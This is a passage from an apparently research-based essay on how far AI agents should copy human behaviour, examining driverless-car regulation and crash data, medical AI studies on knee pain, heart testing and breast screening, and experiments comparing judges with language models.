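None of these studies tested how λ or q should vary between domains, so the following advice is an inference from their results and the five considerations. The reliability of the benchmark should probably count most. Overestimating an action's value by 1 point multiplies its odds by 1.3 at λ = 4, but by 55 at λ = 0.25. A developer should therefore avoid setting λ far below the typical error in Q. If people dispute the values themselves, a high λ or a q close to 1 is safer.

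If partners rely on familiar behaviour and have no time to learn anything else, λ should be higher. But the developer should set separate values of λ for modelling partners and for controlling the agent, as in Diplodocus.

The effect of human error depends on whether people share it. If most of the error is noise, the developer can remove it from the human reference policy, then keep the agent close to the result. But if 95% of practitioners make the same mistake and 5% get it right, the right action becomes more likely than the mistake only when it is worth at least 2.9 × λ more, so λ has to be low. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still make that mistake half the time.

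The developer should include in Q any harm to third parties that they can measure. They can set q for harm they can't predict according to how much of it people would tolerate. If couriers cause an average of 0.02 points of hidden damage per delivery and neighbours would accept 0.1, q should be at least 0.2. This works only if the human conduct is itself acceptable, so it wouldn't work for a cartel's pricing.

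Accountability is a reason to set a higher λ or q where courts rely on custom. A quantilizer's q may also be easier to explain in court than λ. With q = 0.2, the operator can say that the agent is at most five times as likely as practitioners to take any given action in the same situation, and an expert can check this against the records.

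## What does the evidence support in driving?

A driverless car should negotiate with other drivers much as people do, but the evidence gives little reason for it to copy their rule-breaking or their reaction times. Regulators have gone further in driving than in most domains, and they compare the car with a human driver who is more careful than many on the road.

### What the UN rules require

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle model before it goes on sale, as EU members do. A Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, an automated car must drive at least as well as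 a competent human driver.

A letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, quotes the draft Global Technical Regulation, under which a car must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", must not cause collisions and must comply with traffic rules. These requirements set a minimum level of safety, so a manufacturer can't comply just by showing that its car drives the way people do. A car that faithfully copied ordinary drivers would fail the last two requirements.

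The Alliance supported the regulation but objected that it doesn't define this driver or explain how to prove that a car is as good. That would be a serious flaw in a pass-or-fail test, but the session reports in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on such tests than on audits, monitoring after sale and a "safety case", the manufacturer's evidence that its car is safe enough. Whoever assesses the safety case still needs some idea of what a careful driver would do.

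The UN's draft guidance leaves much of this to manufacturers. A summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, allowing for differences between countries. They can choose between two approaches or combine them, and the guidance does not rank one above the other. A reference-driver approach compares the car with a model of a human driver in the same situation. A behaviour-based approach checks whether the car does what careful drivers do, such as keeping a safe distance.

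The choice between a reference driver and a behaviour-based test affects how human-like the car has to be. A car compared with a reference driver can do something no person would do, as long as the result is at least as safe, whereas a behaviour-based test requires it to drive in a recognisably human way. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) favours assessing behaviour because simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions. A car that tailgated for a whole journey without hitting anything could pass a collision test.

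The legal status of these texts is less settled than the announcements suggest. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027, not in the "roughly one month" that UN News reported in June. The other text has no automatic effect on American law, and the law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the wording. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

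### Building a careful driver out of numbers

An older rule shows how regulators turn a careful driver into numbers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h. It requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and that:

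time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by v, measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent a crash, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take effect.

Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van cuts in at 30 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the van cuts in 10 metres ahead, the car has to avoid it. If the gap is 7 metres, the car has to do only as well as a competent and careful driver could.

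The regulation also models how that driver responds to a cut-in. The model driver starts to perceive it when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. He then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to brake fully. In the example, his car would get 9.6 metres closer to the van before he began to brake.

A later version of the regulation added a second model, which brakes earlier and in proportion to the danger. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The second braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it overreacted to small sideways movements. The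 researchers concluded that the first model was not the competent driver it was meant to represent and that the second seemed overly careful.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the first model, because the sample contained only drivers who had avoided a crash. A careful driver with average luck might not have avoided one in all 38 cases. But the sample came from 685 events, of which only three were crashes, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A car could therefore outperform the regulation's first model and still do worse than attentive people.

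Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has its own simulated reference driver, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. In 2022, Waymo reported simulating fatal crashes from Arizona, replacing the driver of one vehicle with either this reference driver or its software. The reference driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. The comparison is demanding because nobody drives with full attention all the time.

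But a reference driver of this kind tests only the response to danger. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate assumes the person was driving at the same speed as the Waymo when the child appeared. A driver who had noticed the school might have been going more slowly, and the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the child. A behaviour-based test could assess whether 17 mph was too fast for that street.

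### Fewer crashes than which drivers?

Waymo's crash record compares well with that of human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reports a study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

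The most serious crashes are rare, so estimates for them are less certain. If robotaxis had two such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, the reduction would be 90%, but with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 99%. Waymo's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries should therefore include its confidence interval.

Researchers also disagree about which drivers to use for comparison. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and people in old cars without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Newer cars therefore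 account for little of Waymo's advantage. The same paper mentions a San Francisco study that compared robotaxis with Uber drivers, who do the same job.

None of these groups consists only of careful drivers. Suppose impaired and distracted people drive 20% of all miles and cause half the crashes. Everyone else then crashes at 62.5% of the average rate, and a car with 68% fewer crashes than average has 49% fewer than those drivers. If the impaired and distracted drivers instead cause three-quarters of the crashes, everyone else crashes at 31% of the average rate, and the car's advantage disappears. So Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers, but weaker evidence that they meet the UN's standard.

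A system with a good overall safety record can still have a dangerous weakness, such as a tendency to hit parked fire engines. Regulation No. 157 requires evidence that a system won't increase risk, either overall or in any relevant type of situation.

Jang therefore compared the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, using 828 reports filed by operators from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of human crashes reported to the police. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. Jang used a language model to sort the reports by type, and the result for turning crashes was less certain when he allowed for the model's mistakes.

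An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which matched 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones, seems to conflict with this. It found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but that their odds of a crash were 1.98 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles when turning and 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk. As Jang points out, the study includes cars with driver-assistance systems, and it compares risk within each situation rather than shares of all crashes. Both findings could be correct, but the dawn and dusk result suggests that developers should check performance in poor light separately.

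### Timing and gaps

Traffic law leaves many small decisions to drivers. The US Federal Highway Administration notes that driving also depends on local custom and "implicit negotiation" between drivers. For instance, when two cars reach a four-way stop together, the more assertive driver often goes first, regardless of who has the right of way.

Waymo's cars used to give way every time. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, an NPR interview, the reporter Katherine Bindley says the company made them "confidently assertive", so a car that arrives first is now more likely to go first. A Waymo manager told her that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. The interview gives the company's reasons for the change but includes no before-and-after measurements, so it doesn't show that the change worked.

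Simple arithmetic supports the manager's point. A car waiting to turn across a stream of traffic needs a gap of at least T seconds. If vehicles pass at random, at an average rate of r per second, the average wait is:

(e^(rT) − 1 − rT) / r

| Shortest gap the car accepts | Average wait, one vehicle every 6 seconds | Average wait, one vehicle every 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |
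| 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 71 seconds |

A car that waits for a 10-second gap in oncoming traffic before turning, instead of a 5-second one, waits about 13 seconds longer on average in light traffic and over a minute longer in heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, some drivers stuck behind it may try a risky way round. An oncoming driver may also slow down to let the car turn, then find that it doesn't move.

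Passive driving could also cause rear-end crashes, because the driver behind expects the car to go. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.121 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. The ratio alone can't show how much of this difference comes from driverless cars hitting fewer vehicles and how much from being hit more often. Suppose a human driver hits ten cars and is hit by ten over some distance. A robotaxi that hits one and is hit by ten over the same distance is in 11 crashes instead of 20. One that hits two and is hit by 16 has almost the same ratio, but is in 18 crashes.

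Jang thinks the data show no sign that abrupt braking causes people to run into driverless cars, because the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% compared with 65%). That doesn't settle the question, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when someone hits it. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars in the same position. Some of the driverless cars had probably stopped to avoid a crash, while others may have stopped where nobody expected them to.

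Developers therefore have the best reason to match human behaviour in the timing of a car's actions. Other drivers have to coordinate with the car and have a second or two to guess what it will do, and the law often allows it more than one choice. Training methods that keep a car's behaviour close to human driving data can teach it human timing. But the car should copy the gaps careful drivers choose, since people turning across traffic sometimes misjudge it. The low share of turning crashes among driverless cars may partly reflect greater caution. Developers can look for the right level of caution by recording how long a car delays others, how often other drivers brake sharply for it, and how often they hit it.

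### Obeying the rules

Tesla tried copying human drivers at stop signs and had to remove the feature. Its driver-assistance software let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The car could do this only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, according to the recall report Tesla filed in early 2022 with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla turned the feature off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

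Many drivers would consider those conditions sensible, but they relied on the software to detect everyone nearby. The other conditions would not have protected a cyclist it missed. A full stop gives the car another chance to detect that cyclist, and it causes little disruption because drivers behind already expect a car to slow almost to a halt at a stop sign. Nobody showed that rolling stops had caused harm, so the case is better evidence of what regulators accept than of what is dangerous.

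The evidence about Waymo is harder to interpret. Bindley describes cars that changed lanes without signalling, and one that made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, California. Waymo told her that it hadn't programmed its cars to bend the rules. The company may have accidentally encouraged rule-breaking when it made the cars more assertive, but one U-turn is not enough to tell.

The school-bus cases are more serious. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 violations in one school year and reported more after Waymo changed its software. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, and federal accident investigators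 opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

People also pass stopped school buses illegally, but that doesn't show that Waymo's cars learned it from them. The software may have misread the situation. Even if the cars did learn it from people, they should stop for the bus, because the rule is clear, a violation endangers children who have no say in the matter, and no other driver benefits when the car breaks it.

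California has also changed who is held responsible for such violations. State law didn't let the police in San Bruno ticket a car without a driver, so when they stopped the car, they could only talk to a remote operator. Under AB 1777, a law passed in 2024, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer since 1 July 2026. The notice itself carries no fine, but the manufacturer has to report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

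This makes common human violations much riskier for a fleet. Suppose the police catch one rolling stop in 10,000. Someone who makes five a day will be caught about once every five and a half years. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each make 50 a day will receive ten tickets a day, all addressed to one company. An individual can treat an occasional ticket as bad luck, but the company's tickets would show that its software routinely breaks the rule. Australia also plans to hold companies responsible. NTC's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System* says the planned laws will cover a system's safety throughout its life.

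Obeying every traffic rule literally can be wrong. A car may have to cross a solid line to get past a fallen tree, or drive through a red light when a police officer waves it on. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also points out that American traffic laws vary between states and often call for judgement. Developers can list the exceptions that police and courts accept, and make the car follow the rules in all other cases. An exception should not go on the list just because human drivers often break the rule.

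### Emergencies

There is no reason for an automated car to copy human reaction times. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the model driver in Regulation No. 157 covers 16 metres before starting to brake. Stopping in the remaining 9 metres would require braking at 10.7 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 4.3 m/s². The faster reaction also helps the driver behind, who has to respond to moderate braking instead of an emergency stop.

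Quick reactions are useful only if the car reacts to the right things. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag would cause crashes behind it, and the second driver model in Regulation No. 157 may have a milder form of this fault. Regulators haven't fully agreed on what cars should react to. At one meeting, UNECE experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They left the matter for further discussion.

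Self-driving cars need more human judgement at emergency scenes than for emergency braking. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each junction as a four-way stop. Many of them first asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up while the cars blocked the streets. Human drivers misjudge dark junctions too, but they don't all depend on the same remote staff. A fleet that shares one cautious rule can stop all at once, so developers need to test it with hundreds of cars needing help at the same time.

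Staying put can also be the wrong response after a crash. The draft Global Technical Regulation required cars to remain stationary until a road safety agent told them to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that help may be far away in parts of the United States. A person whose car still worked would usually pull over if it was safe.

For firefighters and police, the most useful car is one that follows their instructions. AB 1777 requires companies to provide an emergency phone line and a way for officials to speak to someone through the car. Companies must also order their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official request. No human driver could receive such an order directly from the fire service, so in this respect a car can do better than people by not matching their behaviour.

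## What does the evidence support in medicine and in courts?

A medical agent should depart from what doctors usually do when good records of patients' health show that something else works better. Courts rarely have comparable records, so there is much less reason to replace a judge's decision, except where the law gives her no discretion.

### Pain that the X-ray grades missed

About 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States have osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't capture, or from something outside the knee, such as stress. Doctors need to know which, because surgery and physiotherapy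 treat only the knee.

In 2021, Emma Pierson and her colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients. It learned to predict how much pain the patient had reported in that knee, instead of the radiologist's grade, which developers would normally use. The researchers then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than non-Black patients.

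| Patients compared | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

From the X-ray alone, the network explained nearly five times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grades did. It also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned to recognise Black patients' X-rays and predict more pain for them. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades, compared with 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

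An agent trained to agree with radiologists would have repeated their omission, even if it had averaged many grades, because the radiologists all used the same scale.

In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score doubled the share of Black patients' knees that met the study's criteria for a knee replacement, from 11% to 22%. Nobody has operated on these patients to see whether their pain went away, so the study doesn't show who should have surgery. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, so it is a poor guide to any one patient. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the X-ray the network was using. The next step would be a trial of surgery for patients whom the network scores as severe and the radiologists don't.

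### Too many heart tests, and too few

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack (a new blockage in the arteries of the heart). Doctors can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries. These tests cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Catheterisation can also cause a stroke or kidney failure, but a patient with an undiagnosed blockage may die.

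The data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of these tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. They then estimated how much the hospital paid for each year of life that testing saved.

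| Tested patients, by predicted risk | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,352,466 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Highest fifth | $46,017 |
| All tested patients | $89,714 |

A common limit for worthwhile treatment in the United States is $150,000 per year of life gained. Testing as a whole looks like good value by that standard, but 62% of the tests cost more than that. The doctors ordered many tests for patients who predictably wouldn't benefit.

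It was harder to show that doctors also tested too few people. They tested only 38.3% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group. As in the bail study, results for the rest were missing, and the doctors may have had information that the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked.

In this case, the doctors' extra information mattered a lot. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as the doctors had found. The researchers then added electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for the patients who had them. The predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. A hospital that followed the first model alone would have ordered many useless tests.

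The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients afterwards. An untested patient can still have a heart attack, so the outcome can be observed, unlike that of a jailed defendant, who has no chance to miss a court date. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, including 3.3% who died. The combined rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, and clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk reaches 2%. The true rates may be higher, because the records included non-fatal problems only if the patient came back to the same health system.

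It is unlikely that doctors left these patients untested mainly because they recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment. The untested patients whom the model flagged averaged 58.5 years old, close to the 57.8 of tested patients, while those with a recorded reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. Many of the flagged patients hadn't had an ECG, which doctors give to anyone they even slightly suspect of having a heart problem.

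The researchers also compared emergency shifts with high and low testing rates, much as the bail study compared lenient and strict judges. Patients overall did no better on high-testing shifts. But among high-risk patients, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were 32% less likely to die in the following year (2.5 percentage points). This is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because it doesn't rely on the model being right about any particular patient.

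Mullainathan and Obermeyer think doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. An agent that copied these doctors would over-test people with chest pain and overlook people whose heart attacks start with nausea or weakness. Paying hospitals to test less wouldn't solve the problem, because the teams that tested fewer low-risk patients also tested fewer high-risk ones.

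The study is less clear about how many more patients doctors should test. Depending on the assumptions, the number they wrongly left untested was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number they tested. An agent could reasonably start by recommending an ECG for the untested patients at highest risk, because an ECG is cheap and would show which of the model's predictions to take seriously.

### Trials that followed the patients

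Hospital records can suggest that an agent would do better than doctors, but a trial can measure whether patients benefit when doctors use it. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this for breast screening, with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

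Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused any harm. More informative results, published in 2026, covered interval cancers, which appear between screenings and are often ones that the earlier screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that the system was not appreciably worse, which it did, but it hasn't shown that using the system reduces deaths.

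A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, shows that expert ratings of care can improve without a measurable improvement in patients' outcomes. The study covered about 40,000 visits. In some of them, a language model checked the clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with this help made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the number of patients who said they still felt unwell about a week later did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

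The warnings may still have helped. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so a study would need far more patients to detect a modest benefit. For now, the only evidence of improvement is that doctors agree with the decisions.

Many tests of diagnostic chatbots use written cases and compare the chatbot's answer with one that doctors have approved. If the doctors are wrong about a case and the chatbot is right, the chatbot loses a mark. These tests can help rule out a bad system, but they can't justify departing from normal practice. They may still reassure a hospital's lawyers, since courts have often judged doctors by what other doctors do.

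### When patients want different things

Even with perfect predictions, some medical decisions have no correct answer that applies to everyone. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can expect to live ten months with chemotherapy, three of them in hospital, or eight months without it, almost all at home. An agent that maximised survival would recommend chemotherapy, while one that maximised time at home would advise against it. More data would improve the forecasts but wouldn't show which of the two she should care about.

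If 70% of doctors recommend chemotherapy for a terminally ill patient, an agent that learned from them would apply a typical doctor's priorities to her decision. It would do better to explain what she can expect with and without chemotherapy, ask what she wants from the time she has left, and leave the choice to her. Reading a mammogram is different because nearly every patient wants the same thing, which is to know whether she has cancer.

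Many medical tasks combine the two kinds of question. A scan may show a slow-growing tumour in a man of 85, and a biopsy can establish whether it is cancer, but whether to have an operation depends on what he wants. An agent could be better than any doctor at reading his scan and still have no basis for deciding what to do about the tumour.

### A war crimes appeal

Judges face questions of value much more often than radiologists do, and experiments suggest that judges don't answer these questions as lawyers expect. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Between versions of the case, they varied whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no legal relevance.

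The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention what the defendant was like.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that students at elite American law schools did the opposite. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o.

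| Who decided the appeal | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They describe some of their attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts can't show what different training would do.

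The more likely cause is the model's training data. Language models learn about judging largely from published opinions, in which judges explain their decisions in terms of law. Posner makes this point in a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, where he calls the reasoning in opinions the "official story". GPT-4o may therefore have imitated judges' writing well but their decision-making poorly. To copy their decisions, a developer would need records of the facts that influenced judges but didn't appear in their opinions.

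### Did the judges make a mistake?

A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, points out that the result can show that judges are either fallible or wise. The judges let a legally irrelevant fact affect their decision, and GPT-4o didn't. That is a mistake by the judges if the law is the benchmark, but if judges are supposed to temper the law with a sense of justice, GPT-4o failed to do part of the job.

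Posner and Saran lean towards the second view. They argue that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so a model that resembles students has a serious limitation. But judges can be better than students overall without being better in this respect. For instance, experienced drivers are safer than learners, but they may well be worse at checking their mirrors.

The strongest evidence that the judges made a mistake is that none of them defended what they were doing. Someone who thinks a defendant's character should affect the result can say so, and the other side can then reply. The judges may have considered sympathy a good reason but known that an opinion isn't supposed to mention it, or they may not have realised it had influenced them.

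Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so the judges may have been entitled to give it little weight. *Judges in the Lab* reports an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal, and precedent barely had a detectable effect there either. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke among the 31 American judges, but it doesn't settle whether judges are right to treat precedent this way, because they could share either a sensible view or a bad habit across countries.

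### A simpler case with newer models

In a second experiment, on a more technical question, 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident (Klerman and Spamann, 2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*). Some judges had to apply a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a standard, which deliberately leaves more to the judge, and choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

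The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and none that sympathy did. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, a 2023 summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman add that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs. Judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard also tended to decide as the older rule would have required.

Posner and Saran later gave this case to newer language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, though some other models didn't. In his lecture, Posner said that the human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The original experiment had been public for years, so it may have been in the models' training data and helped them. The question was also narrow, the kind a judge might ask a clerk to research.

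This experiment makes it harder to defend the judges' departures from the law as discretion. Mercy can't explain them, because sympathy had no detectable effect. Posner and Saran counted every departure as an error, but they accept that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using discretion the standard gives her, so some of the "errors" under the standard may have been legitimate. That defence doesn't work for the judges who had a clear rule, and it is reasonable to conclude that they made mistakes.

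Showing judges both versions of a case could help settle the matter. In the lung-cancer experiment, people who saw both wordings often realised they had contradicted themselves. A judge who saw the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants side by side might say the difference shouldn't matter, in which case her original decision was a mistake by her own standards. Or she might defend treating them differently, and lawmakers could then decide whether they agree. Researchers should try this with real judges, since Holste and Spamann (2025) conclude in their review of the field, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, that lay people usually behave very differently from judges in legal tasks.

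### Why the losing side needs reasons

A patient whose tumour is found in time benefits however the radiologist found it, but someone who loses in court needs to know why in order to decide whether to appeal and what to argue. If three higher judges reverse the decision, that shows they disagree with it, but it doesn't test the decision against an outcome. It is like a second radiologist disagreeing with the first before anyone has done a biopsy.

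Several legal scholars think that language models can't supply the right kind of reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if they could accurately predict what a good judge would decide, because their predictions would come from correlations between features of legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. Suppose such a system rules against a tenant because her lawyer's brief reads like briefs that usually lose. The prediction might be correct, but it gives her no reason to accept the result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related objection, that putting words on a page isn't enough to make them a legitimate interpretation of the law.

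In his lecture, Posner also doubted that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to people. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character detectably affected the judges' decisions, but their written reasons left it out and discussed precedent, which had no detectable effect. The judges therefore didn't give the losing side their real reasons, which a court may owe it.

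A model is easier to check than a judge in one respect, because an investigator can rerun a case with only the defendant's character changed, while a judge would recognise the repeated case. So a model may be more transparent than a person about hidden influences that someone has thought to look for, however accurately its written reasons explain its decision.

People can hold a judge responsible in ways that don't work for a model, because she holds a public office and others can criticise how she uses it. Posner says of cases that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..." This is an argument about who should have power, and better test results for the model wouldn't answer it.

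It also doesn't follow that an agent should copy judges. An agent that learned to favour sympathetic defendants would do so in every court that used it. If it had also learned from judges' opinions, it would cite precedent as its reason. If sympathy ought to count, lawmakers can state which facts matter, and the agent can openly take them into account.

### From filing deadlines to prison sentences

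Suppose the law gives people 30 days to file an appeal. An agent can count the days, and it should count them the same way for everyone, however sympathetic their circumstances. Following the rule consistently may be a weakness in a war crimes appeal, but this job requires it. Many deadlines have exceptions, though. If a court can accept a late appeal for "good cause" and someone files on day 33 after a week in hospital, the agent should pass the case to a person rather than guess from past cases whether the judge would be lenient.

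Courts have begun with tasks at this end of the range. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat says some courts are experimenting with AI to check whether filings follow court rules. He suggests they could also try letting it decide minor cases if everyone involved agrees, and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket. Such cases seem a sensible place to experiment, because little is at stake and people like Lat could refuse. The American Arbitration Association has gone further and developed an AI system for private disputes, according to University of Chicago Law School. Consent matters there too, but a customer who agreed to arbitration in the small print of a phone contract has consented in a much weaker sense than Lat would have.

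Sentencing is the opposite case, because it depends on more than the risk of another crime. If one person broke a shop window and another killed someone while driving drunk, almost everyone would want the court to give them different sentences, even if each had a 10% chance of reoffending. Predictions of future crime couldn't justify that difference, because the risk is the same.

An agent that always gave judges' average sentence would remove the noise but keep any harshness they share, and no later outcome would reveal the mistake. A more limited agent could show the judge the sentences other judges gave in the 50 most similar cases. To go outside that range, she would have to explain why, and the defendant could challenge her explanation on appeal.

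## What does the evidence support in bargaining and in buying for someone else?

An agent that bargains for someone needs to predict how people behave, including their errors, but it doesn't have to behave that way itself. An agent that buys for someone should follow the client's tastes and principles, but not copy choices she makes only because of how a shop presents its goods. Purchase records alone rarely show whether a choice came from her tastes and principles or from the shop's presentation.

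### Why the textbook offer loses money

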